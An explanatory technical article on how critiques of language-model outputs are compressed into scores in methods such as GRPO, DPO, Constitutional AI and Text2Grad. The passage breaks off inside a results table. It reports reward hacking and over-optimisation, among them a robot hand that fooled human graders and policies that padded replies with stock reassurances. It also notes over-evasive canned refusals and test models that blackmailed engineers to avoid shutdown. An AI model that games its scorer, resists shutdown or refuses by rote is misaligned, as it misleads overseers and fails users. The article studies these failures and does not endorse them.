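# Does language feedback turn back into a scalar signal during training?

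## What it means for a critique to become a number

Learning from language feedback is a family of methods for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person, a program or another model reads an output and writes a comment on it, called a critique, which the training process uses to change the model. A critique usually contains a verdict, which could also be expressed as pass or fail, a score or a ranking. It also contains a reason, which explains where the fault is, what it is, or how to fix it. In the critique "Reject: the second sentence gives a figure that does not appear in the article", "Reject" is the verdict and the rest is the reason.

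The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) finds that most large training pipelines rely mainly on labels recording which of two answers an annotator preferred. Pipelines that collect critiques often reduce them to scores or preference labels before training, which loses information. Designs that use critiques range from Constitutional AI to SDPO. In Constitutional AI, a model critiques and rewrites its own answers, and a separate phase trains on preference labels from a model. In SDPO, the model rereads its own attempt with feedback. Whether the words of a critique make a difference depends on what each design optimises.

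### From feedback to weights

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model's weights are the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. When they are fixed, the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response.

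To improve a model's weights, engineers define a loss, a single number that goes down as the model does better on the training data. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient. Feedback can affect the model only through the loss or the data used to compute it.

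Feedback can enter training as a likelihood target, a text whose probability training raises. The loss is $-\log \pi(y^\ast \mid x)$, where $y^\ast$ might be an answer that an expert wrote or one that someone rewrote after reading a critique. Feedback can also enter as a scalar reward, one number for a whole response, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

Preference labels usually go through an extra stage, the fitting of a reward model, before they train the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure as three steps: collect human judgements of the model's outputs, fit a reward model that imitates those judgements, and train the policy to score well with the reward model. The usual fit assumes that a response with reward $r_1$ beats a response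 with reward $r_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, so a response that scores one point higher wins about 73 per cent of the time. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the choices people made.

Feedback can lose information even when it contains no language. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value one type of action at 1. They value another type at 10 in 40 per cent of cases and at 0 in the rest, when they overlook its merit. The second type has a higher average value, 4 rather than 1, but it loses most comparisons, so a system trained on those comparisons will avoid it. Language could convey far more per judgement, but Casper and colleagues regard capturing it in a reward model as a hard inference problem because people speak imprecisely and use language differently across cultures.

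### Three claims that sound alike

"It all becomes a number in the end" can mean that every gradient step lowers some scalar loss. This is trivially true of every training method that uses gradients, whatever form the feedback takes. It is true even when a model learns to predict encyclopaedia articles, where nobody has graded anything.

It can also mean that training ranks each response by one number. This is a real restriction, but some methods avoid it, for instance by giving different weights to different tokens in the same response.

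On the strongest reading, a critique becomes a number only if the number depends on nothing but the verdict. Suppose two critiques both end in "reject", and a grader who reads them in full gives 0.3 to the summary with a missing name and 0 to the summary with an invented figure. The policy still receives one number per response, but that number depends on the reason for the rejection, so the condition isn't met.

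All three readings hold at once in the plain version of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe as the workhorse of current training on checkable reasoning problems. The model answers the same prompt several times, and an automatic checker marks each attempt, or rollout. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout, a signed weight by which the update raises or lowers that rollout's probability. In the simplest version the advantage is the reward minus the average reward of the group:

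$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

With four rollouts that score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.43, which changes the advantages to 1.73 and −0.58. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) writes this divisor as an optional factor because some implementations set it to one. In both versions, every token of a rollout receives the rollout's advantage. If a wrong proof has 300 tokens and a single mistake near the end, the correct steps get the same weight in the update as the mistake.

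If all four rollouts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, even if four critiques explain four different mistakes. Groups in which the rollouts are all right or all wrong are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that with eight rollouts per prompt, they make up 44 per cent of groups on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

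### Which policy a reward makes optimal

Advantages describe one step. To see where a reward leads if training goes on to the end, one needs the full objective, and in practice the objective usually includes a restraint. Without one, models in reinforcement learning often drift into nonsensical text that happens to score well. Designers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

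$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. For a single prompt the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

The best policy has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in full. Define

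$$\pi^\ast(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^\ast(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective, the reference policy cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\ast).$$

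The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only at $\pi = \pi^\ast$, so $\pi^\ast$ is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result with the reference policy as the prior and the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence for agents that act over many steps.

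For example, suppose the reference model produces a good summary with probability 0.2, one with an invented figure with probability 0.5, and one with a missing name with probability 0.3. A checker gives the good summary a reward of 1 and the others 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The good summary's weight grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and after normalisation the three probabilities are about 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. Both bad summaries are now rarer, but their ratio is still five to three. Under any pass-or-fail reward, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every passing response by one common factor and that of every failing response by another, so training cannot penalise one kind of failure more than another, no matter how long it lasts or how $\beta$ is set.

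The formula also runs backwards. Pick any target policy $q$ that gives positive probability to exactly the responses the reference policy can produce, and set

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

If $r = \beta \log(q/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, then $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ equals $q$, $Z$ equals 1, and $q$ is the optimal policy for this reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy, and that each set of such rewards contains exactly one of this form. Their training method, DPO, uses this result to learn from preference labels without a separate reward model.

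Suppose a tutor objects strongly to invented figures and hardly at all to missing names, and wants the three probabilities above to be 0.65, 0.02 and 0.33. With $\beta$ at 0.5, rewards of about 0.59, −1.61 and 0.05 produce those probabilities. The tutor may never have written down a number. Even if the model reached that policy by imitating rewritten answers, we could still describe the result afterwards as the optimum of a scalar reward.

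So we learn very little about a method from the fact that it uses a scalar. A reward that can take any value for any response can describe practically any policy, while a pass-or-fail reward can describe only a narrow set. Methods differ in what the number depends on and who can influence it.

### The same-verdict test

We can test whether a training method uses the reason given in a critique by changing the reason, keeping the verdict fixed, and seeing whether the weight update changes. If the update stays the same, the method has discarded the reason somewhere between the critic and the weights.

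A news article reports that a town council voted to close its library, with the chair, Maria Okafor, casting the deciding vote. The model's summary reads: "The council voted to close the library, saving £2 million a year." Two critics correctly give this summary the same verdict, "reject", one because the £2 million figure isn't in the article and the other because the summary doesn't name Okafor.

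Under GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, the summary scores 0 in both cases. If its group contains one success and two other failures, every token in the summary gets an advantage of −0.25 in both cases, so the two updates are identical. A preference label also produces identical updates, as long as both critics prefer the same rival summary.

Now suppose an editor revises the summary in response to the critique, and the revision is used as a likelihood target. If the critique objects to the figure, the revision reads "The council voted to close the library." If it objects to the name, the revision reads "The council voted to close the library on the vote of its chair, Maria Okafor, saving £2 million a year." The two revisions produce different updates, and training on the second raises the probability of the invented figure. A method that uses the reasons in a critique can therefore reinforce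 errors the critique doesn't mention.

A method that assigns weights token by token would also treat the two errors differently. The update can lower the probability of the tokens that make up the invented figure, but the response contains no tokens for the missing name.

In a real pipeline, swapping one critique for another risks changing the score too, because a critique's wording tends to vary with its severity. Anyone who makes the swap must therefore hold the score fixed manually. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyzes HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators gave preferences, scores and written comments on the same pairs of answers. Given the direction of the preference, a simple classifier could still extract about 0.89 bits of information about its strength from the comments. When the comments were shuffled among annotators, it extracted essentially none.

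In the same analysis, the preference label alone captured most of the information needed to recover the annotators' majority preference, and comments added only a modest amount. This is unsurprising, since the label and the majority preference are both verdicts, and it is little evidence of how much a reason would help in repairing an answer. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* draws a similar distinction, treating binary labels as efficient for setting a general direction and language as more useful for targeted improvement.

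The test also allows for reasons to help earlier. A critic who has to write out an argument before deciding may well decide better, and the policy then benefits from the argument, but only through the better verdict.

### What a policy would have to fool

There are three questions to ask about any method that starts from critiques. The first is whether the reason given in a critique changes the update. The second is which policy would be optimal if training succeeded completely, since a method may respond to reasons at every step and still have the same optimal policy as an ordinary reward. The third is what a policy would have to fool to gain credit it does not deserve.

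The answer describes the method's gaming surface, the set of ways to improve the optimised quantity without improving the work. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged from flat images whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. It exploited human judgement from a single camera angle. Gaming a reward model means exploiting a neural network's guess about human approval, and gaming a program checker means exploiting a set of tests.

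Cheating of this kind often shows up as over-optimisation, the stage of training at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurement. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

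The gold score climbed, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n follows $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. Under reinforcement learning the form is $d(a - b\log d)$, which also falls eventually. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more labels both helped. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given distance and worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

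Those models were of the GPT-3 generation, but the same pattern appears in later methods such as DPO, which train no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The problem persists without an explicit scalar, as we would expect from the converse above.

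Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since added the role of data. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation brings no gain and risks harm. Their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit the predicted dependence on $M$. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 per cent.

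The proof's limit on what comparisons can achieve depends only on how many distinct responses were compared, so replacing each label with a perfectly accurate score would not lift it. The theoretical model assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so judging one gives no information about the rest. But a reason such as "do not give figures that the article lacks" applies to many responses that nobody has compared. If a training method could use that reason, the limit would not apply in this form. A method that first turns the critique into a label loses what the reason implies about other responses, and the policy faces the usual risk of over-optimisation against whatever produced the label.

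### How much of the language survives

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that use verbal feedback in training and orders them by how much they compress it. The table runs from least to most compression.

| Family | What reaches the weight update | What becomes of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-conditioned modelling | A prompt, a critique and a revised answer | Stays in the model's input, in its own words |
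| Self-improvement | The model's own outputs, after a filter | Helps decide what to keep, then disappears |
| Process supervision | A score for each step of the reasoning | Leaves the location of the fault |
| Preference shaping | One scalar from a comparison of two responses | Disappears |

The ordering reflects how much text remains in the training signal, which is only loosely related to how much the reason influences the update. Some early work that the survey places in the first family discarded the critique and trained only on the revised answer. The revision still depended on the critique, so a different reason would have produced a different update, as with the library summary.

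The middle of the table is more doubtful. A filter that keeps or discards whole outputs transmits one bit about each of them, so two critiques that both lead to "discard" have the same effect. A score for each reasoning step contains no language, but a critique that faults step three will lower the probability of different tokens than one that faults step seven. By the same-verdict test, process supervision therefore preserves more of a critique than filtering does, which reverses the survey's order. Tayal and colleagues suggest that rate-distortion theory, which describes how much a signal loses at a given degree of compression, might one day measure what survives when a critique is converted to a scalar. Such a measure would have to count the location of a fault as well as the words that describe it.

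## Constitutional AI, where critiques end as preference labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, for training a chatbot to avoid harmful answers. A short list of written principles, the "constitution", replaces human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model critiques and rewrites its own answers. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers, and its choices become preference labels for reinforcement learning. The reasons in the critiques affect the weights in the first stage, but the second stage passes on only the labels.

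### Critiques and revisions

The first stage starts with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not trained to avoid harm. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model wrote the rest. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then receives a second instruction to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the hacking. There are 16 such pairs of instructions, each with a different emphasis, and the pipeline draws one at random for each of four rounds of critique and revision.

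Bai and colleagues then took a model that had only been pretrained to predict text and fine-tuned it on the prompts and the revised answers from all four rounds, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests. The training data doesn't include the critiques, so a critique affects the weights only through the revision that follows it, which the model is trained to make more likely.

This stage passes the same-verdict test, because critiques with the same verdict but different reasons produce different revisions. In another example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. By the third round, the answer condemns theft and suggests food banks. The third critique says the condemnation should be stronger, and the revision adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique, apparently written under a principle about young children, says the talk of illegality is too intense, and the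 revision drops it. Both critiques fault an already harmless answer, but they change the likelihood target in opposite directions.

When Bai and colleagues skipped the critiques and asked for the revision directly, small models produced more harmful revisions, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. They read samples from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The instruction to revise already lists the kinds of harm to remove, which may be enough for a capable model. However, they measured the revisions with a harmlessness score, which might not capture the difference between the third and fourth revisions above.

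### Why opposite reasons give the same gradient

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answers each harmful prompt twice. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers (marked A and B) and one of 16 new principles. One principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. In the basic version, the feedback model does not write a critique. The label is its probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next token, rescaled to add up to one.

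Researchers combine these harm labels, one for each of the 182,831 prompts, with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train a preference model, which the previous section called a reward model. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score under this model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), by analogy with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

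Let $p$ be the label, meaning the probability that A is better, and let $\Delta = r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)$ be the gap between the scores that the preference model gives to the two answers. The previous section's formula for the chance that one response beats another is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who proposed it in 1952. With $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ as the probability that A wins, the loss for one comparison is

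$$L = -\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

When a person simply picks A, $p$ is 1 and only the first term remains. The gradient with respect to the preference model's weights is

$$\nabla L = \big(\sigma(\Delta) - p\big)\,\big(\nabla r(x, y_A) - \nabla r(x, y_B)\big).$$

It contains the prompt, the two answers, the label and the model's current scores, and there is no place in it for a reason.

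Suppose answer A to the would-be shoplifter is "Stealing is wrong and illegal. A food bank could help you this week", and answer B is "I can't answer that." One judge prefers A because it condemns the theft, and considers the food bank irrelevant. Another prefers A because it suggests the food bank, and dislikes the moralising. Both put the probability that A is better at 0.8. If the preference model currently scores the two answers equally, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.5 and the first factor is −0.3 for both judges, so the updates are identical. From this comparison alone, the preference model could learn to reward condemnation or practical help. If it learns to reward condemnation, the second judge's label has contributed to a reward for the moralising that judge disliked.

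Many comparisons together can resolve what a single comparison leaves ambiguous. If other pairs contrast a moralising answer with a plain one, and the second judge's view prevails in those pairs, the preference model can learn that moralising counts against an answer. The judge could have stated this in one sentence, but the pipeline has to infer it from many preference labels, and it can do so only if the answers in the sampled pairs happen to differ in how much they moralise.

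DPO, which does without a separate reward model, has the same property. Write $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the reward implied by the policy itself. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$, and its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

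The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is large when the policy ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. The factor depends on the policy's current probabilities and on the label, so the two judges again produce the same update. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both implied rewards are zero and the factor is one half for every pair. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the update raises the probabilities of the sentence about the food bank and the sentence about the law with the same weight.

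### Reasoning before the label

Bai and colleagues also tried a version in which the feedback model writes out its reasons. They used chain-of-thought prompting, telling the model to think step by step about which answer was less harmful before choosing. On 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, this made large models noticeably more accurate. Sampling five chains of thought and averaging the resulting probabilities improved accuracy slightly more. Writing out reasons can therefore improve the verdict, a possibility that the same-verdict test leaves open.

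The reasoning also made the labels overconfident. A chain of thought usually ends by naming the better answer, so the feedback model assigns that answer a probability close to 1. Without the reasoning, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so choices made with 70 per cent confidence were right about 70 per cent of the time. Policies trained on the overconfident labels learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping the labels to between 20 and 80 per cent helped slightly, and clamping to between 40 and 60 per cent helped more, so Bai and colleagues used the narrower range for their main results.

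The Bradley–Terry loss shows why such a drastic step could help. For a single comparison with label $p$, the loss is smallest when the score gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.99 gives a gap of about 4.6, and a label of 0.6 gives a gap of about 0.4. A label of exactly 1 has no finite optimum, so the gap can grow as long as training continues. Under the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$, a gap of 4.6 multiplies the odds of A against B by 99, while a gap of 0.4 multiplies them by only 1.5.

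Nearly every label began close to 0 or 1, so the clamp moved nearly all of them to 0.4 or 0.6. An answer that explains how to hurt someone and an answer that is merely tactless then lose their comparisons by the same margin, even if the chains of thought describe the difference at length. The version with the most reasoning thus produced labels that recorded little more than which answer was preferred. Even so, the resulting policy seemed slightly more harmless, and slightly less helpful, than the one trained without chains of thought.

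### Harsh and boilerplate replies

Crowdworkers who talked to the models and chose between their replies judged that both versions of the second stage made the policy more harmless than the first stage had. But Bai and colleagues report that over-trained policies responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such policy correctly called the idea false and harmful, then assured the questioner of their worth and offered to listen if they wanted to talk.

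Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. A comforting sentence presumably helped some replies win their comparisons when the alternative was cold or offensive. Once the preference model learns to reward such sentences, a policy can raise its reward by adding one to any reply, even when the user doesn't need comforting.

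A written critique could include the objection that the reassurance is irrelevant to the question, but in this pipeline the objection can affect training only by changing which answer is preferred. If both answers end with the same reassurance, no label can penalise it, and this happens more often as the policy uses the phrase more. Bai and colleagues propose, as future work, refreshing the preference model with new AI labels during training so that it keeps up with the policy. That would help only while some sampled answers still lack the phrase.

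The remedies that Constitutional AI tried all change the label before it reaches the preference model. It rewrote some principles to discourage choosing answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", drew on all 16 principles when producing labels, and used graded or clamped probabilities instead of zeros and ones. The evidence that these steps produced better and more varied replies is mostly qualitative.

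Human labels had led to a different fault. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers chose the more harmless of two answers, which favoured refusals even when they were useless, and the resulting policy often met sensitive questions with a canned refusal. For the 2022 evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones when both were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the policy trained on the old labels was rated less harmless late in its training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The policies trained on AI labels were almost never evasive. Changing the labeller and principles had stopped evasion from earning undeserved credit, although over-training revealed another way to earn it.

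### Reward models that read a critique first

A critique can also enter the process one step later, as something the reward model reads before it gives a score. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had a language model write a critique of each answer and appended it to the answer. If $y{:}c$ is the answer $y$ followed by its critique $c$, the loss is

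$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w{:}c_w) - r(x, y_l{:}c_l) - m\big),$$

where the margin $m$ is larger when annotators had expressed a stronger preference. They trained on 5,000 human comparisons, starting from three different models and using critiques from six. They then tested how often the reward model scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for which the better answer is known. The table averages the accuracies they report for its four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), in per cent, with critiques from the weakest and the strongest critic.

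| Starting model | No critiques | Critiques by Llama 2 7B Chat | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 49.7 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| Command 35B, base | 56.5 | 57.3 | 68.0 |
| Command R 35B, already fine-tuned | 69.5 | 61.2 | 70.4 |

Guessing would score 50. Good critiques helped the base models a great deal, and Ye and colleagues estimate that one high-quality critique is about as useful as 40 ordinary preference pairs. For the model that had already been fine-tuned, five of the six critics lowered the average, and the sixth, GPT-4 Turbo, raised it by less than a point. These figures are now dated, since by October 2024 the benchmark's public leaderboard included a reward model that scored above 90 per cent in all four categories.

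*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a separate critic. Its system, Critic-RM, writes a critique of an answer and then scores the answer and critique together. To make training data, a language model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a mark from 1 to 10. The method keeps a pair of answers only if the one people preferred has the higher average mark. The language model then summarises the critiques or picks the best. Training concentrates first on writing critiques and later shifts towards predicting the score, because reward models tend to overfit when trained repeatedly on the same comparisons. The paper reports accuracy 3.7 to 7.3 per cent higher than that of standard reward models and of language models used as judges.

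The first filter checks only the score each critique gives. A critique that gives a bad answer a low score for an imaginary fault passes as easily as one that finds the real fault, and the same language model then has to separate the two. The accuracy gains in both experiments also don't show how much the reasons contribute, because a critique that calls an answer mostly wrong gives the reward model a verdict as well as reasons.

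These systems still preserve more of a critique than Constitutional AI's labels do. If the critique changes but the preference label doesn't, the reward model's input changes, and its score may change too. But the policy receives only one number for the whole response, so under GRPO the update cannot single out the faulty words. The policy can also benefit from a new kind of mistake, because an answer that gets an undeservedly favourable critique may score higher.

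### How far better labels help

One defence of these methods is that the signal's quality matters more than its form. If reasons make the labels more accurate, fewer bad answers earn high scores, so the policy has less to exploit. Two results support this. Constitutional AI ended evasive refusals, and Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models and more labels reduce over-optimisation.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how much such an improvement helps. Suppose the reference policy adds a pointless reassurance to 1 per cent of its answers, and the reward model overrates those answers by 2 points but otherwise scores all answers equally. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the optimal policy adds the reassurance 36 per cent of the time. If better labels halve the error to 1 point, the rate falls to 7 per cent at the same $\beta$. But if the designers then halve $\beta$ to optimise more strongly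 against the improved reward model, the rate returns to 36 per cent.

So the reply is right as long as the amount of optimisation stays fixed. Better labels let a policy move further from its starting point before errors in the score dominate, and in practice that may be enough. But training still rewards the policy for finding answers the scorer overrates. Accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs is a weak guide to how many overrated answers remain, because optimisation makes them more common than they were in the test. Ye and colleagues assume that a reward model with higher test accuracy will train a better policy.

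### Written principles in training since 2026

Anthropic still uses a constitution, but its role has changed. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's earlier constitution, a list of separate principles, with a long explanation of the values it wants the model to have and the reasons for them. Claude uses this document to generate several kinds of training data: texts that help it learn the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings correspond to the second stage of the 2022 pipeline. The model can be trained to predict the other kinds of data directly. When a text explains a principle, the reason is part of what the model is trained to predict, so a different reason would produce a different update.

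The argument for explaining principles is about how a model generalises from its training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person. This training might teach the model that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and the model might carry that attitude into unrelated situations. As with the two judges, the same behaviour fits a good reason and a bad one, and training on the behaviour alone does not determine which the model learns.

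*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this view. It followed earlier tests in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that training on prompts very similar to those tests greatly reduced the blackmail but did not improve results on a separate assessment of the model's behaviour. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably did improve behaviour, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. Demonstrations of good conduct were often not enough, and the most effective training also taught Claude to explain the reasons for it. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and the first shows that a narrow measure can improve while the behaviour it is supposed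 to represent stays much the same.

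## Text2Grad and rubric rewards, where one critique becomes several scores

Some methods divide an evaluation into several scores. Text2Grad scores phrases in the answer, which preserves the location of a fault. Rubric rewards score the answer on each item of a checklist, recording which requirements it failed. Most rubric methods add the item scores together before updating the policy.

### Marking good and bad phrases

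Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, start by having GPT-4o write a one-paragraph critique of each answer and then quote the phrases that the critique praises or faults. They prompt it to reason step by step first and to quote only phrases that its critique supports. For a summary, it may quote at most two good phrases and two poor ones.

A program searches the answer for the exact text of each quote and works out which of the policy's tokens it covers. It discards quotes that don't match, which are between 0.9 and 2.5 per cent of them depending on the dataset. Every token in a good phrase scores +1, every token in a poor phrase scores −1, and the rest score 0.

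Omissions are hard to mark because there is no phrase to quote. In one example, GPT-4o criticizes a summary for leaving out a writer's worry about rejection, and marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. The prompt allows this because phrases that more important content could replace count as poor. Training then makes the policy less likely to use those words, even if they are accurate.

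### Training the reward model and the policy

A smaller reward model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, learns from these annotations to write the critique and then the list of phrases, so the critique can influence which phrases it picks. Training raises the likelihood of the critique's text, so a different critique would change the reward model's weights differently.

During policy training, the reward model critiques each new answer and marks its phrases, and a program converts the marks into token scores $\delta_t$. The update uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far one step can move the policy. Leaving aside the KL penalty and a learned estimate of the scores still to come, which PPO subtracts, the advantage of token $t$ is

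$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k.$$

Because the factor $\gamma\lambda$ is typically about 0.95, a bad phrase also lowers the advantage of the words before it, which may have led to the mistake.

### An answer with three spans

Suppose the summary of the library story reads "The council voted unanimously / to close the library, / saving £2 million a year." The vote was not unanimous, and the article gives no figure for the savings. Three critics each notice one problem and reject the summary, but all three approve of the middle span. For simplicity, each span counts as one token.

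| Complaint | Span 1 | Span 2 | Span 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The article gives no figure for the savings | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The figure makes the closure sound too attractive | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The vote was not unanimous | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

With $\gamma\lambda$ at 0.95, the first complaint gives the spans advantages of about 0.05, 0.05 and −1. The third gives −0.05, 1 and 0. A pass-or-fail reward would be the same for both complaints, so Text2Grad passes the same-verdict test when the reasons concern different spans. The first two complaints concern the same span, and their updates are identical.

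A negative score also doesn't indicate which words should replace the faulty ones. Suppose that after "saving" the policy gives "£2" a probability of 0.6, "£1" 0.3 and "money" 0.1. A model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token, called a logit. A small step of size $\eta$ against "£2" changes the three logits by $-0.4\eta$, $+0.3\eta$ and $+0.1\eta$, because each alternative's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already had. "£1" therefore gets three times the boost of the honest wording, "money", although the first complaint rules out both invented figures. SDPO, a later design, instead takes its token-level signal from a copy of the model that is given the feedback.

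If training does not discount later scores, and each score depends only on the text so far, the objective is the expected total, shown in the last column of the table, minus the KL penalty. The total is an ordinary scalar reward, with the same kind of optimal policy as any other. Marking the spans helps assign credit for the total to the right words during training.

Because the total adds up token scores, a praised phrase of ten tokens earns 10 points, while a single wrong digit may subtract 1. A policy could therefore offset an error by lengthening the phrases that the reward model scores positively.

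### What the phrase scores add

Wang and colleagues tested Text2Grad on summarizing Reddit posts, programming in Python and answering general questions. The main baseline was PPO with one score per answer. In the table, ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Method | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Code, average % solved | Questions, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
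|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| PPO, one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
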